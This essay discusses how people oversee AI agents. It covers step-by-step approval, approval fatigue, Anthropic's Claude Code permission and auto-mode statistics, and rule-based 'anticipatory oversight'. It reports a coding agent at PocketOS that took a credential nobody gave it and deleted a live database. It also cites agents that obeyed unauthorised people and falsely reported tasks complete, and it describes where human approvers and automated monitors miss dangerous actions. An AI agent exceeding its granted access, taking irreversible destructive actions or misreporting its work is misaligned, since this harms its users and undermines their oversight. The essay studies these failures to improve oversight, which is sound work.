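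## Agents: approving each step or setting the rules beforehand

A doctor checking a drafted reply can judge the whole text before it is sent. An agent acts while it works, so it may already have sent emails or deleted files by the time there is a finished result to check.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "Secretary Agent", an AI agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, turns down low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, and some of the material is confidential.

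The group leader could approve every action, but if the agent handles 40 items an hour and she needs 45 seconds for each, she will spend half of every hour on approvals. Developers of coding agents have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that if an agent asks before every command and file change, its user can't start a large task and walk away.

She could instead look at the week's totals every Friday, which takes a few minutes but is too late to prevent some harms. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript about half a dozen times, each time to someone who asked for it and had a plausible reason. On Friday she can stop it from sending more copies, but she can't get back the ones it has already sent.

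Approving each step might not have helped with another of their examples. An agent declines a group leader's meetings for sensible reasons, such as a clash with an earlier booking. Students tend to ask at short notice, so they lose out to journalists and collaborators. The group leader might approve every refusal and still be dismayed to learn that she had hardly seen her students all week. The harm comes from the pattern of refusals, so someone judging them one at a time may find nothing to reject.

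### What approving does to the approver

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents also makes people worse at supervising them. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on. Operators are therefore least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in.

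The most immediate effect is approval fatigue, in which people who answer one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also lose "situation awareness", a grasp of what the system is doing and what state the work is in. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on developers who became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it, and beginners may never acquire that skill.

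These problems need different remedies. A break can help an approver who is tired, but not one who doesn't know what the agent did in the previous 40 steps or who has lost a skill after a year without using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, grouping related actions for review, and regular practice without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, which they present as a risk and not as something researchers have observed. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success when they train the next model, the training will reward whatever led a tired user to approve quickly. Models might then learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

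Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Some of the research they cite on fading skills studied people who use AI to write essays or solve problems, not people who approve an agent's actions. Users may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This prediction is plausible, but there is stronger evidence for approval fatigue.

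### How often people say yes

Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The difference between plans and individual requests is more revealing, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the requests. People seem more willing to object when asked about what they want done, although some may have rejected a plan just because they had a better idea.

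Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate model assesses each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the check missed, and 110 got past both.

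Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default instead of manual approval. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands five times as often as the testers who had already answered 50 requests, they would still approve three out of four.

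The automated check also makes mistakes. When Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. A program can fairly easily recognise that a command deletes something, but it has much more difficulty telling whether the user wanted the deletion. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

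Experienced users tend to stop approving individual steps. According to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Interrupting the agent instead of approving each step may be a better use of their attention, but the study didn't establish whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks.

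### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted the live database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was working in a separate test environment when it found that its credentials didn't match. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it searched the code without stopping to ask for help, found an API token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The whole thing took nine seconds. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) relays a post by PocketOS's founder, who wrote that his team had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't known that it could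 delete anything.

Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, so Railway's system treated the deletion as a valid request. Deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which programs use, deleted it at once.

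An approval gate at the start of the task wouldn't have helped, because fixing a problem in a test environment was a reasonable thing to ask for. A gate just before the deletion might have helped, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A developer could have read it carefully and still assumed it referred to the test copy. To be useful, the approval request would have had to state that the agent was about to permanently delete the live database.

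A better point to require human approval was when the agent went looking for a credential nobody had given it. Even a tired person can understand a request to use a token from an unrelated file, and the answer should nearly always be no. The rules of Anthropic's automated check forbid this kind of search by default, but PocketOS was using another company's product.

Two other precautions required no approval. A token limited to web domains couldn't have deleted the volume, and a 48-hour delay would have let somebody restore it. Railway (2026) has since extended the delay to its API. Both work even if the agent ignores its instructions and nobody is watching, but somebody has to set them up before the agent starts.

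The PocketOS case was easy in one respect, because everyone agrees that an agent working on a test copy shouldn't delete the live database. It is much harder to say in advance how an agent should handle a week of someone's correspondence.

### Writing the rules and revising them

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight," in which a person controls an agent by setting and revising the rules it works under. They would keep approvals and interruptions, but the rules would determine when the agent has to ask for them.

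Setting the rules beforehand resembles supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy compared to supervising an office. But a human secretary learns a lot from training and colleagues, and can say whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues think an agent can't be relied on to do either, so the group leader has to write down more than she would for a person.

She begins by writing a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. Hers might include:

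- purposes, such as answering routine messages promptly and keeping her mornings free for research;
- authorisation boundaries, such as a ban on sending unpublished manuscripts outside the group;
- considerations, such as her responsibility for her students' progress;
- escalation triggers, such as asking her about any message that contains a complaint.

Other reasons can outweigh these considerations. For example, the agent can normally turn down journalists who write uninvited, but not one who turns out to be an old collaborator. Nobody could list every such exception, so Baum and colleagues require an "articulated" specification, which contains what the group leader can state now, rather than a complete one.

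The agent then acts within the agenda. Its training and instructions should make it responsive to her reasons, including distal ones such as her commitment to her students. Other limits should hold even if the agent ignores what she wrote. For instance, she could give it an email account with no access to the manuscript folder.

Next she inspects the record for patterns as well as individual mistakes. Suppose she finds that 14 of the week's 20 refusals went to students. She had never written down that supervision takes priority over press interviews, because she had never needed to. She may also find cases where two of her reasons conflicted and the agenda gave the agent no guidance. The inspection also gives the students a chance to object.

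Finally, she revises the agenda and lets the agent continue. She might add that supervision requests take priority over interviews, and that the agent must ask her before it refuses a fourth student in any week. Baum and colleagues describe the process as a spiral because each round should make the agenda more detailed. Some rounds might take a day, while a broader review with the students might happen once a term.

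### Four ways it can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, each of which could happen to the group leader:

- In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable. She forgets to mention supervision, so the agent treats a student like any other person asking for a meeting.
- In a translation failure, the software doesn't turn an adequate agenda into something the agent can use. She writes that only co-authors may see a manuscript, and the set-up tool shortens this to "share manuscripts with collaborators".
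- In a compliance failure, the agent has the right rule but doesn't follow it. It sends a manuscript to a journalist despite the ban.
- In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda. She stops opening the Friday log in March, and the refusals continue until a student complains.

Baum and colleagues say the evidence for compliance failures is especially clear. They cite a 2026 test in which live agents obeyed people who had no authority over them and reported unfinished tasks as complete.

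The user is usually responsible for failures of specification and inspection, and the provider for failures of translation and compliance. It may be difficult to tell which kind of failure has occurred. If a manuscript reaches a journalist, for example, the leak alone doesn't show whether the set-up tool mistranslated the rule or the agent broke it, so the provider has to keep a record of what the agent received.

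Harm can also occur without any of these failures. Even if the group leader writes a sensible agenda and inspects the log every week, a confidential draft might still leak in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues argue that she would still owe the draft's author an explanation, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability" and sensibly distinguish it from blame, which she could avoid with a good enough answer.

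### Values where the instructions run out

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, addresses the same gap in people's instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says that models need values to use "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The five values in the new version are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

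If the Secretary Agent ran on an OpenAI model, it would therefore follow the group leader's agenda in addition to the Model Spec. The Model Spec could help with things she forgot. It defines care partly as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which might lead the agent to detect that the students were losing out. But that definition doesn't determine how much a student's needs should count against the leader's instruction to keep her mornings free.

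Examples could make this clearer, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have "overdetermined answers". If every consideration supports the same answer, an example teaches a model little about what to do when considerations conflict. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance for companies on writing such documents and list eight open problems.

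The Model Spec is also harder to revise than the group leader's agenda. She can change a line on Friday and hope to see a difference on Monday, whereas OpenAI relies on training to get its models to follow the Spec. When it published the new version, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models didn't yet fully reflect it and said it was exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, which explains the reasons for the values it sets out. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to that document.

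### Is this control, or only design and hope?

Someone who writes rules for an agent and then leaves it to work has designed how it should act and hopes that it will act that way, because written rules can't keep outcomes within the desired range by themselves.

Baum and colleagues reply that the rules have to be revisable while the agent is in use. The group leader must be able to change a single consideration, and the change must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect the actions she inspects next. They don't consider the arrangement functioning oversight if every revision requires retraining the model. The agent also has to track the agenda. If she adds the rule about students and the refusals stay at 14 out of 20, she doesn't control them, however well she has written the agenda.

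This works well for harms that build up gradually, but not for those that are serious the first time. If the agent makes the same mistake twice a day and she inspects the log after five working days, it will have made it about ten times before she can correct it. That is tolerable for badly timed meetings but not for leaked manuscripts, which require a hard limit or a delay like Railway's.

Inspection is still a form of review. At 30 items an hour, a 40-hour week produces 1,200 actions, and somebody who reads them all will get as tired as an approver does. Baum and colleagues accept that a record no human can read is useless for oversight, that an unsupported person won't keep up with the work, and that written agendas and regular inspections can turn into "oversight theatre". They suspect that current agents don't meet their requirements, and conclude that organisations should defer high-risk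 uses until agents do.

A more basic worry is that if nobody can completely specify a good summary, nobody can completely specify good conduct either. A week of correspondence involves hundreds of texts, and also decisions about who should receive them. Baum and colleagues agree that a complete specification is impossible, but say their approach doesn't need one.

They are partly right, because some rules for an agent's behavior are much easier to specify than the quality of a text. The group leader can state which folders the agent may open, whom it may write to and how much it may spend, and a program can enforce these limits without judging whether any of the letters are good. Such limits could have prevented the damage at PocketOS.

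The rest is as open-ended as before, and no rule settles whether a refusal is kind enough for a struggling student. Escalation triggers help only if the agent recognises the cases they apply to, and an instruction to "ask me about anything sensitive" leaves the agent to decide what is sensitive. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models did well on neatly packaged ethical examples but had trouble picking out morally relevant details among many irrelevant ones. Newer models may be better at this. But if the agent treats a student's plea for help as routine, the group leader will see it only if she happens to find it among the 1,200 actions in the log.

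Revision has a similar limit in police work. Once somebody discovers that a summary left out the push, the force can instruct its software to include any provocation a witness describes. The software should then include the next push, but it may still leave out a witness's admission of having been too far away to see clearly. The force will learn about that omission only if somebody goes back to the statements.
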